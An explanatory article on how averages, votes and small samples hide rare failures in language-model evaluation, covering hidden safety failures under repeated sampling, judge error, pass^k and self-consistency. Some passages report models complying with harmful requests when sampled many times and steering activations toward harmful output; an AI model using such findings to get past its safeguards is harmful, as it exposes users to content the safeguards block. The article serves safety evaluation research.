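# Whether averaging many model outputs or ensemble members hides minority behaviour and rare failures

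## What does averaging do to a set of model outputs?

In machine learning, averaging means replacing many results with a single number, answer or model. Researchers have many results to combine because a language model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, two training runs of the same design produce different models, and a benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of questions. Averaging includes the arithmetic mean, votes among answers, pooled predictions and merged sets of weights. All of these can lose minority behaviour, meaning behaviour that only a small share of the outputs, inputs or models show. Minority behaviour may be right or wrong. One kind is the rare failure, an unwanted output with a low probability on each attempt.

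Suppose two models each attempt a task 1,000 times, and a judge scores every run between 0 and 1. The first model scores 0.95 on 990 runs and 0 on the other ten. The second scores 0.9405 on every run, so both have a mean of 0.9405. A third model that scores 0.94 on every run never fails, but it would rank below the first on any leaderboard sorted by mean score.

### The arithmetic of a rare failure

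The first model's scores form a mixture, a distribution made of two component distributions:

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon F_1$$

Here $F_0$ is the distribution of scores on ordinary runs, $F_1$ is the distribution on failures, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of failures. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, every ordinary run scores 0.95, and every failure scores 0. The statistician Peter Huber used this formula in 1964 to describe data with a small share of bad measurements, and *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) calls it the standard way to model such data.

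If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the means of the two components, the mean of the mixture is

$$\mu = \mu_0 + \varepsilon(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0.95 + 0.01 \times (0 - 0.95) = 0.9405$$

The failures lower the mean by only 0.0095, even though each one gets the worst score the scale allows.

A shift of that size is hard to tell from noise. The standard error of a mean is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the true mean, and it equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. The first model's standard deviation is $0.95\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 0.0945, so with 100 runs the standard error is 0.00945. The failures shift the mean by about one standard error. In general, when all runs within a component have the same score, the shift measured in standard errors is $\sqrt{n\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$ for $n$ runs. The severity of the failure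 cancels out because a worse failure increases the shift and the standard deviation by the same factor. The first model needs 396 runs for the shift to reach two standard errors, and more if the ordinary runs vary too.

That calculation uses the true standard deviation, which nobody knows in practice. About 37% of 100-run samples from the first model contain no failures. Someone with such a sample would report a score of 0.95 with a standard error of zero.

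If all 1,000 runs are available, reporting the standard deviation alongside the mean distinguishes the two models (0.0945 against 0), but it doesn't show how the scores are distributed. A model that scored 1.00 on about 72% of runs and 0.79 on the rest would have the same mean and standard deviation as the first model, yet its worst run would still be fairly good.

### When the mean falls where no output lies

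Averaging loses information in a different way when neither component is rare. Suppose a model scores 0.2 on half its runs and 0.8 on the other half. The scores are bimodal, meaning they form two separate clusters, and their mean is 0.5. The mean in the earlier example was close to the usual result, but here no run scores near it.

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) shows that a neural network trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, learns the average of the target values for each input. If an input has several correct targets, their average may not be correct. Bishop proposed a network that outputs a mixture distribution, described by the share, centre and width of each component, instead of a single value.

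He also pointed out that the average is exactly right when the targets are class labels. If the labels are coded as 1 for the class that applies and 0 for the others, their average is the probability of each class. When 70% of the images that look a certain way are cats, the average for "cat" is 0.7, which still shows that 30% are not cats. That information is lost only if someone later picks the most probable class and discards the probabilities.

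### What the mean, median, mode, percentile and minimum keep

| Summary | 990 runs at 0.95, ten at 0 | 0.9405 on every run | 500 runs at 0.2, 500 at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9405 | 0.9405 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.9405 | 0.5 by convention; anything from 0.2 to 0.8 qualifies |
| Most frequent value | 0.95 | 0.9405 | a tie between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 1st percentile | 0 | 0.9405 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.9405 | 0.2 |

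The model that sometimes fails has a better median and a better most frequent value than the model that never fails. Both figures would stay the same if it failed 499 times instead of ten.

The 1st percentile, defined as the lowest score with at least 1% of the runs at or below it, is 0 with ten failures but 0.95 with nine. The result also depends on the software. With ten failures, NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, by default interpolates between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores and returns 0.9405, which happens to equal the mean.

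The minimum shows how bad the worst run was but not how often such runs occur, so one failure and 900 equally bad failures give the same value. Adding runs can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minima from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses both the mean and the minimum for tasks that a run either passes or fails. Its Pass^1 is the average share of runs that succeed, and its Pass^n is the share of tasks on which all n runs succeed. If 0.95 counts as a pass and the first model's 1,000 runs are attempts at one task, its Pass^1 is 0.99 and its Pass^1000 is 0.

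A low minimum is a reason to read the output, since a zero can have several causes. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separated wrong answers from outputs that hit the length limit before giving a final answer. Among 300 paired outputs on a mathematics benchmark, five were cut off this way under a limit of 2,048 tokens and none under 8,192. A longer limit might eliminate some of the ten zeros.

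Statisticians usually complain that the mean is too sensitive to outliers, not that it hides them. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that one bad observation can make the mean arbitrarily large, while the median stays bounded until bad values reach half the data. With scores between 0 and 1, however, one run among $N$ can shift the mean by at most $1/N$. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) says that most robust methods identify the cases that come from the minority component and then reduce their influence. Someone looking for failures wants to identify those cases without reducing their influence.

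The best summary depends on how errors are penalised. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the best single-number forecast for different penalties: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and a quantile when errors in one direction are penalised more than errors in the other. For example, the 1st percentile is best for someone who loses 99 times as much from an overestimate as from an equally large underestimate. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) adds that the most frequent value is best when every wrong answer is penalised equally. The paper describes this penalty as seldom relevant to forecasts of numbers, but it is the one a grader applies when marking a model's answers only as right or wrong.

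The choice of error measure can change which forecaster scores best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true mean, while a pessimist gave 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the distribution is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean.

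### Why people average

The main reason for averaging is to reduce noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's score can change between two evaluations by more than the reported gap between two models. In the public leaderboard it re-analysed, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's varying answers to the same question. Averaging $K$ answers per question divides the second part by $K$ and does not change the first. If answers are scored right or wrong and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging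 four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Without this kind of averaging, a researcher would often mistake chance variation for a difference between models.

The mean is also the right quantity when losses add up. If a company pays one dollar in corrections for each full point of score lost, it expects to pay $59,500 over a million requests with either model in the opening example, so it has no financial reason to prefer one.

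A mean shows how serious rare failures are only if the score measures the loss they cause. A scale that stops at 0 gives the same zero to a garbled reply and a deleted database. If 1 run in 100 causes a $10,000 loss, the mean loss is about $100 per run, but the mean score doesn't show the size of the loss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to average success rates for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time would otherwise look fine.

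Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score is also an average, so it can still hide rare, severe failures. It is one minus the probability of a violation times the expected severity of a violation. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a mild one (0.25) on 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also report the probability and expected severity separately, which makes it possible to distinguish the two agents.

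### What people average

The same arithmetic applies to quite different objects.

- Samples for one prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. The sampling temperature controls how widely it draws: at 1 it follows its own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy sampling. The setting affects what an evaluation can find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests; it complied with 1.6% of them in one greedy output each, and with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.
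- Scores across prompts. A benchmark's headline accuracy is a mean over its questions. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that such single figures conceal failures on rare subjects, and cite medical-imaging models whose high overall accuracy can mask a consistent inability to detect a rare cancer.
- Predictions of ensemble members. An ensemble is a set of models, or of forecast runs, whose predictions someone combines into one.
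- Scores across seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers often train the same design from several seeds and report the mean score.
- Weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, or of several separately trained models, gives one new model.
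- Internal representations. A representation is the vector by which a trained model encodes an input or part of one, and an activation is the value that an internal unit takes on a particular input. Angell and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a set of safe examples and over a set of unsafe ones. Adding the difference between the two averages to the model's activations made harmful outputs more likely.

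### Reporting summaries and combined outputs

Averaging can produce either a reporting summary or a combined output. A reporting summary is a statistic, such as a mean score, that describes a set of outputs without changing them. A combined output is a vote, pooled prediction or merged model that people use in place of the individual outputs or models.

A reporting summary can hide a failure but doesn't remove it. The first model's ten zeros remain in the logs, and anyone who rechecks the scores will find them. Users will also continue to encounter these failures in about one of every hundred requests, however the scores are summarized.

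Combining outputs changes what users get. Suppose the first model's zeros are all the same wrong answer, and its developer now returns the majority vote of five samples. If the samples err independently, users get the wrong answer about once in 100,000 requests instead of once in 100.

Voting can also turn occasional success into consistent failure on a question that the model usually gets wrong. Miller's analysis of temperature shows this, because for a one-token answer, temperature 0 returns the same answer as a vote over unlimited samples at temperature 1. He considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and one, so the mean score is two thirds. At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The mean rises to three quarters,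 even though the model now fails every time on a quarter of the questions, which it would have answered correctly on at least a third of attempts at temperature 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise.

An average can also produce a failure that none of its inputs had. One of Bishop's test problems was to find the joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point. An arm with two segments can often reach the point with its elbow bent either way. Averaging the two sets of angles straightens the arm, so the hand overshoots the target.

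## Can a steady average failure rate hide prompts that fail?

Running one task a thousand times is enough to find a failure that happens once in a hundred runs. Safety benchmarks usually test thousands of prompts instead, with only a few outputs for each. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes the usual protocol as collecting one response per prompt, often at temperature 0, and averaging the results into a score for each risk category. That score can be accurate even when many of the prompts that sometimes fail did not fail during the test.

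### The chance of a clean record

The per-prompt failure probability, $p$, is the chance that one generation for a given prompt fails, with the model, settings and judge held fixed. One generation avoids failure with probability $1-p$. If the generations are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance of no failures in $n$ generations is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The formula also gives an upper bound on $p$ after $n$ trials with no failures. Such a record has a 5% chance when $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or equivalently $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives roughly a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability.

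| Generations | Chance of no failures if p = 1% | Chance of no failures if p = 0.1% | 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 60% | 45% |
| 150 | 22% | 86% | 2% | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The approximation is poor at $n = 5$, but even the exact bound is too high for five clean outputs to rule out a prompt that fails 40% of the time.

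The bound applies to one prompt at a time. If 1,000 prompts each had a failure probability of 2%, about 48 of them would have no failures in 150 generations each.

### Five generations against 150

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how much a small sample misses. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and policies. Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 0.2 and another 150 times in a later, separate run. GPT-4o-mini judged every response. Harmful content and failures to refuse a harmful request counted as unsafe.

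| | Qwen, 5 generations | Qwen, 150 generations | Gemma, 5 generations | Gemma, 150 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

After five generations, Qwen had not failed on 4,923 prompts, but it failed at least once on 790 of them (16.0%) in the longer run. For Gemma, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%). Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

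The two rows of the table behave differently because they depend on $n$ in different ways. With $M$ prompts, the expected share of unsafe responses is the mean of the per-prompt probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i$$

The number of generations doesn't appear in it. The expected number of prompts seen to fail is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

which grows with $n$ as long as some prompts fail sometimes but not always.

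If 1,000 prompts each fail 1% of the time, five generations per prompt produce about 50 failures in 5,000 responses, spread over about 49 prompts. With 150 generations per prompt, there are about 1,500 failures in 150,000 responses, spread over about 779 prompts. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases.

The five-generation run therefore doesn't underestimate the average, but it missed prompts that can fail. If a prompt that fails 1% of the time happens to fail once in five generations, its recorded rate is 20%, and this overestimate offsets the zeros recorded for other 1% prompts. Broadwater's earlier paper claims that shallow evaluation "substantially underestimates operational risk", but the AIRBench averages don't support that.

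Prompts that fail often account for most of the average failure rate. The 771 Qwen prompts that failed in the short run failed in about 2.8 of their five generations on average. If the 790 prompts with hidden failures had each failed exactly once in 150 generations, they would have contributed only 0.09 percentage points to the 7.54% average.

The average can also stay steady when more sampling finds few new failing prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen a safety instruction and tested it on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. When they increased the number of generations per prompt from five to 25, the unsafe rate barely changed, from 0.64% to 0.59%, much as Gemma's had stayed steady on AIRBench. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose only from four to six, and those six produced all 46 unsafe responses.

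The count of 1,554 failing prompts comes from a run of 150 generations and would probably be higher in a longer run. Angell and colleagues found far more failing requests with 10,000 samples per request than with one greedy output. A count of failing prompts is therefore hard to interpret without the number of generations, and extrapolating it beyond the sample requires further assumptions.

The average failure rate is enough to estimate total harm over traffic that resembles the benchmark, if all failures are equally bad. But a developer who wants to block or fix particular prompts needs to know which prompts fail, and so does a business that sends the same prompt thousands of times a day.

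### Choosing which clean prompts to sample again

Sampling all 4,923 clean Qwen prompts 150 times each takes 738,450 generations. Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict from the short run which tenth of the prompts were worth sampling that many times.

They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and added 35 measurements of the text, such as length, punctuation and readability. They then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to estimate how likely a generation was to fail. They used only outcomes from the five-generation run for training.

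The researchers divided the prompts into five groups, keeping prompts with the same intent together so that the predictor couldn't just recognise near-copies. A predictor trained on four groups scored the fifth. They then set aside the prompts that had already failed, ranked the rest by score, and checked how the top 10% had done in the 150-generation run.

For Qwen, 201 of the top 493 prompts (40.8%) had failed, compared with 16.0% of all clean prompts. Those 201 failures made up 25.4% of the hidden failures, while a random tenth of the prompts would contain 10% on average. For Gemma, the top 561 prompts included 40 failures, or 18.7% of its total.

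Some much simpler rules did almost as well:

| How the prompts were ranked | Hidden failures among 493 Qwen prompts | Hidden failures among 561 Gemma prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text measurements | 201 | 40 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest prompts that failed in the short run | 190 | 36 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that failed in the short run | 183 | 39 |
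| Longest prompt first | 65 | 35 |

Most of the useful information for finding hidden failures seems to be that they lie near prompts that fail often enough to be caught in five generations. Using prompt length to find hidden failures worked for Gemma but was worse than chance for Qwen.

About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth of the ranking. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish that a prompt is safe. On StrongREJECT, there were too few hidden failures to show whether the ranking helped.

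Random choice is also a weak baseline, because every method in the comparison uses 150 generations on each prompt it selects. With the same 73,950 generations, a tester could sample every clean Qwen prompt 15 times. If every prompt had a 1% failure probability, this would expose about 14% of them, whereas 150 generations on each of a random tenth would expose 7.8%, because many of those generations would only repeat failures already found. At a failure probability of 0.1%, the two plans are nearly equal. Some of the 2.5-fold gain for Qwen might therefore be available without ranking. Counting the clean prompts that fail within the first 15 responses of the long run would settle this without new generations.

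### Could the judge have created the hidden failures?

All of these counts depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels. To check them, one author scored 200 responses without seeing the labels and agreed with them on 80.0%. Cohen's kappa was 0.598, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The author confirmed 81.1% of the failures that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, and GPT-4o-mini had flagged 76.0% of the failures that the author found.

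These figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered safe, or 16%. Its false-alarm rate in the main experiment must have been much lower, since it flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses in total. Nearly half of the validation responses were failures, so the error rates measured on them don't apply directly to the main experiment.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate becomes a problem under deep sampling. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of safe responses, independently each time. The chance that a perfectly safe prompt gets at least one flag in 150 generations is

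$$1 - 0.998^{150} \approx 0.26$$

With five generations, the chance that a safe prompt is wrongly flagged at least once is only 1%. If all 5,694 prompts were safe, the measured unsafe rate would stay at 0.2% while the number of prompts "seen to fail" rose from about 57 to about 1,477 as more generations were sampled. The AIRBench results show the same pattern.

A false-alarm rate of 0.2% on every prompt would have flagged about 1,455 of Gemma's clean prompts. Only 214 were flagged, which rules out a uniform rate that high. But false alarms could still account for all the hidden failures, at a uniform rate of 0.12% for Qwen and 0.026% for Gemma.

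The ranking's success is some evidence against this explanation, since random false alarms would be unpredictable. However, a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. GPT-4o-mini labelled 77 of the 200 validation responses "non-refusal", and the human considered 17 of those safe. If certain prompts tend to draw answers that the judge mislabels, a ranking trained on the judge's labels would learn to find those prompts.

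People could settle this by rereading the flagged responses from the 1,004 hidden failures, mixed with unflagged responses to the same prompts, without knowing the judge's labels. One confirmed failure is enough to show that a prompt can fail. Prompts with only one or two flags in 150 responses are the most doubtful, and also the quickest to check because they have the fewest flagged responses to read. The readers would also need to check a random sample of responses from prompts with no flags, because a judge that misses a quarter of failures leaves some failing prompts unflagged.

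### Curves that drop to zero for lack of trials

Small samples can also create a false trend. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how three small language models explain a tool that occasionally breaks. The models used the tool repeatedly at eight failure rates, from 20% down to 0.01%. Mao hypothesized that explanations would get longer as failures became rarer and more surprising, then collapse once failures were extremely rare.

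Each cell (one combination of model, conditions and failure rate) had at most 50 trials. At the three lowest rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%), the chance of no failures in 50 trials is 95.1%, 97.5% and 99.5%. None of the 90 cells at those rates had a failure. The models therefore had no failures to explain, and the first analysis appeared to show the predicted collapse.

Mao calls this the empty-tail artifact. The collapse disappeared when a second experiment forced one failure into each empty cell. When models had to explain each failure immediately, they wrote an average of 17.4 to 19.0 words at the three lowest failure rates, down from a peak of 28.4 words at a rate of 5%. Even this gentler curve is uncertain, because a regression on 210 individual failures could not distinguish it from a flat line.

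Mao also points out that the formula predicts between 28.5 and 29.9 empty cells out of 30 at each of these rates, close to the 30 observed. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because all 30 cells at a given rate shared a random seed, so they were not independent draws.

A graph avoids the mistake if it shows the number of trials and the upper bound on the failure rate at each point. For 50 trials without a failure, the bound is about 6%, which is 600 times the lowest rate in Mao's experiment.

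Unequal sample sizes can produce a milder version of the same error. Broadwater's earlier study planned 100 generations per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. If a prompt failed 1% of the time at every temperature, the chance of seeing at least one failure would fall from 63% to 39% to 18%. The average failure rate wouldn't change, but a count of prompts that ever failed would make the model look safer at higher temperatures.

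### Success in one attempt or in all of them

For an agent whose chance of completing a task is $s = 1-p$, the probability of a clean record over $k$ attempts is $s^k$. This is the Pass^n measure from the computer-use study, usually written pass^k. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = s^k$$

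An agent that completes a task 60% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 1.7% chance of succeeding in all eight.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of attempts. It completed 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of tasks all 20 times. The two models differ by 15 points in average success rate and by 37 points in the share of tasks completed every time.

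If Qwen had had the same 51.70% chance of passing each run of every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about two tasks in a million. It actually passed all 20 on about 11% of tasks and none on another 11%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because raising the overall success rate to the power $k$ generally gives a different number.

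Milletarì and Kundu also compared Qwen3.8-27B on these tasks before and after additional training. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, but pass@20 barely changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already complete sometimes. The higher average also hid drops in the observed success rate on 126 of the 507 tasks, although some of those drops were surely due to chance.

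Models can rank differently depending on whether a benchmark counts tasks they complete at least once or tasks they complete every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Grok completed 20 tasks at least once, Gemini 19 and Opus 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok completed one and Gemini none.

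A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones benefits from a high pass@k. Someone who lets an agent issue refunds needs a high pass^k, because a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's account. With harmful requests, retrying helps the attacker, who needs the safeguards to fail only once.

### What a single deterministic output misses

Greedy sampling makes a test repeatable, but repeating the test adds no evidence. If a model begins its reply to some request with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time, 150 greedy runs will all produce the same refusal. The formula $(1-p)^n$ doesn't apply because the runs are not independent draws.

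Even at temperature 0, real systems don't always give the same output for the same prompt. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that computers round off each sum, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the other requests a server is processing. In their illustration, the next word in a recipe is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499, and a rounding difference is enough to change which word the model picks. This variation matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, so it would almost never reveal the 1% compliance in the example above.

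Broadwater found a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0, with 100 samples per prompt, and about 7.6% at temperature 1. He treats the 5.5% rate as evidence that unsafe behaviour is random even at temperature 0. But a prompt with an unsafe greedy output can fail on all 100 samples, and a few such prompts could produce the same average. The share of prompts with both safe and unsafe outputs would show how much of the 5.5% is random.

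Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic testing systematically underestimates the risk of rare, dangerous outputs. This objection is strong when the product samples at a higher temperature than the test. If the product also runs at temperature 0, a user who sends the tested prompt will nearly always get the tested output, and the remaining risk comes mostly from prompts worded differently. Testers then need many paraphrases of each request more than many samples of one wording. Joshi and colleagues report that models which seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording often failed on paraphrases and reordered versions. They also note that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once someone has found it.

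## When does majority voting discard a correct minority answer?

Developers also sample a model repeatedly to get better answers from it. In self-consistency, a method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, a language model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program returns the most frequent final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer of the $i$th of $m$ solutions, the program returns

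$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the sum counts the solutions that end in answer $a$. The user never sees the other answers, so a correct one that loses the vote is gone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose $n$ jurors, with $n$ odd, choose between two options, and each is right with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

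$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is right with probability $p$ above one half. With $p = 0.6$, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, the same juries are right 25% and 2% of the time, so adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to be wrong.

When both conditions hold, it is hard to improve on majority voting. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule does better for annotators who choose between two labels and have the same error rate on both, if each label is more common than an annotator's mistakes.

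Most questions for language models have more than two possible answers, which changes the competence condition. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. The table compares this with a question where the first two probabilities are swapped. A coin toss settles ties.

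| Samples in the vote | Vote is right: correct answer 0.40, main wrong answer 0.45 | Vote is right: correct answer 0.45, main wrong answer 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 64 | 33% | 67% |
| 256 | 19% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% |

In the first case, a vote of three is correct about 41% of the time, slightly more often than one sample, because the scattered answers rarely win. Larger votes converge on the wrong answer. In both cases the leader gets about 45% and the runner-up about 40%, so no rule based only on the counts can determine whether the runner-up is correct.

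### Errors that voters share

Samples from one model for one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. If the model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Over a whole benchmark, the samples' errors are therefore correlated.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, describes the correlation with a common factor $S$, which stands for everything the voters share. For one model sampled repeatedly, $S$ is the question. For several models, it also includes similarities in their training. Once $S$ is fixed, the voters are independent and each is right with probability $p(S)$. In a two-way choice, the share of correct votes then tends to $p(S)$ as the number of voters grows, and

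$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

provided that $p(S)$ is never exactly one half. More votes can't reduce this limit.

Suppose a model is right with probability 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. One sample is right 70% of the time. A majority vote over unlimited samples is right 80% of the time, but it is always wrong on the questions the model usually gets wrong, as in Miller's true-or-false example.

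Aksu also works out how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between two voters' correctness, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At $\gamma = 0.2$, ten voters are worth about 3.6 and 64 are worth about 4.7. No number of voters is worth more than five.

This effective number doesn't determine whether the vote is right. That depends on how often the voters have the same wrong answer as their most likely one. The model in the example above has $\gamma \approx 0.19$. Another model might be right with probability 1 on half the questions and 0.55 on the other half. Its errors are more strongly correlated ($\gamma \approx 0.29$), yet an unlimited vote would always be right because $p(S)$ is always above one half.

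Different models are less likely to share an error. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared two ways of choosing among the answers. The first was a majority vote of the 12 solutions. The second was a vote by a panel of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each of which solved the problem once without seeing those solutions. On 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, Qwen's vote picked the correct answer on 11 and the panel on 17. Those 17 were all the problems for which any of Qwen's 12 solutions was correct, so the panel recovered all six correct answers that Qwen's vote had discarded.

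On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel recovered very little. It scored 35.9%, against 33.3% for Qwen's own vote, and the difference was not statistically significant. A perfect selector would have reached 53.0%.

Liu also measured how often every panel member gives the same wrong answer. This never happened on the AIME problems, but it happened on 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the last figure to MMLU-Pro's ten-option format, which he says forces wrong answers to coincide. But if wrong answers were spread evenly, more options would make them coincide less often. Four models that were all wrong would choose the same answer once in 27 times with four options and once in 729 times with ten. Shared misconceptions are a more likely explanation, although errors in the answer key would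 produce the same pattern.

### Correct answers that lose on most questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the harm from majority voting on each question separately. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models without special training for long reasoning, answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times at temperature 0.7. The figures below come from the third version of the paper.

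| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Mean accuracy, vote of 64 | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Mean accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls on most questions, because a vote of all 64 samples turns each question's accuracy into either 1 or 0. A question gains 60 points if the correct answer wins with 40% of the samples, but loses only 10 if the correct answer has 10% and is outvoted. Accuracy therefore falls whenever the correct answer appears at least once but doesn't win. The figures imply that Qwen's vote was right on 73 questions, that the correct answer appeared but lost on 112, and that it never appeared on the other 13.

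"Most questions" makes the loss sound worse than it is, because a fall from 2% to 0 counts the same as a fall from 47% to 0. The questions also have only four options, so random guessing would pick the right answer about 16 times in 64 samples. Some of the outvoted correct answers were probably lucky guesses, particularly Llama's, since its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected by chance.

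The evidence that voting raises Qwen's mean accuracy is also weak. Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. On those 151, Qwen's mean accuracy was 0.318 with or without voting, but voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them.

A developer could avoid the losses by voting only on questions where it helps. Bahuguna tested two rules, which he calls gates, for recognising these questions from a few samples. The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns the leading answer if at least 75% of them agree on it. Otherwise it votes with 64. The entropy gate draws four samples and stops there if the model's average uncertainty per token is low. Neither gate changed accuracy by more than 0.002 from that of always using 64 samples, even though choosing the best number of votes for each question with hindsight would have added roughly 10 to 12 points to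 Qwen's one-sample accuracy.

Even strong agreement among samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer. When at least three quarters of Qwen's 64 samples agreed, their answer was right on 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6% (10 of 35), slightly lower than when its samples were most divided, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

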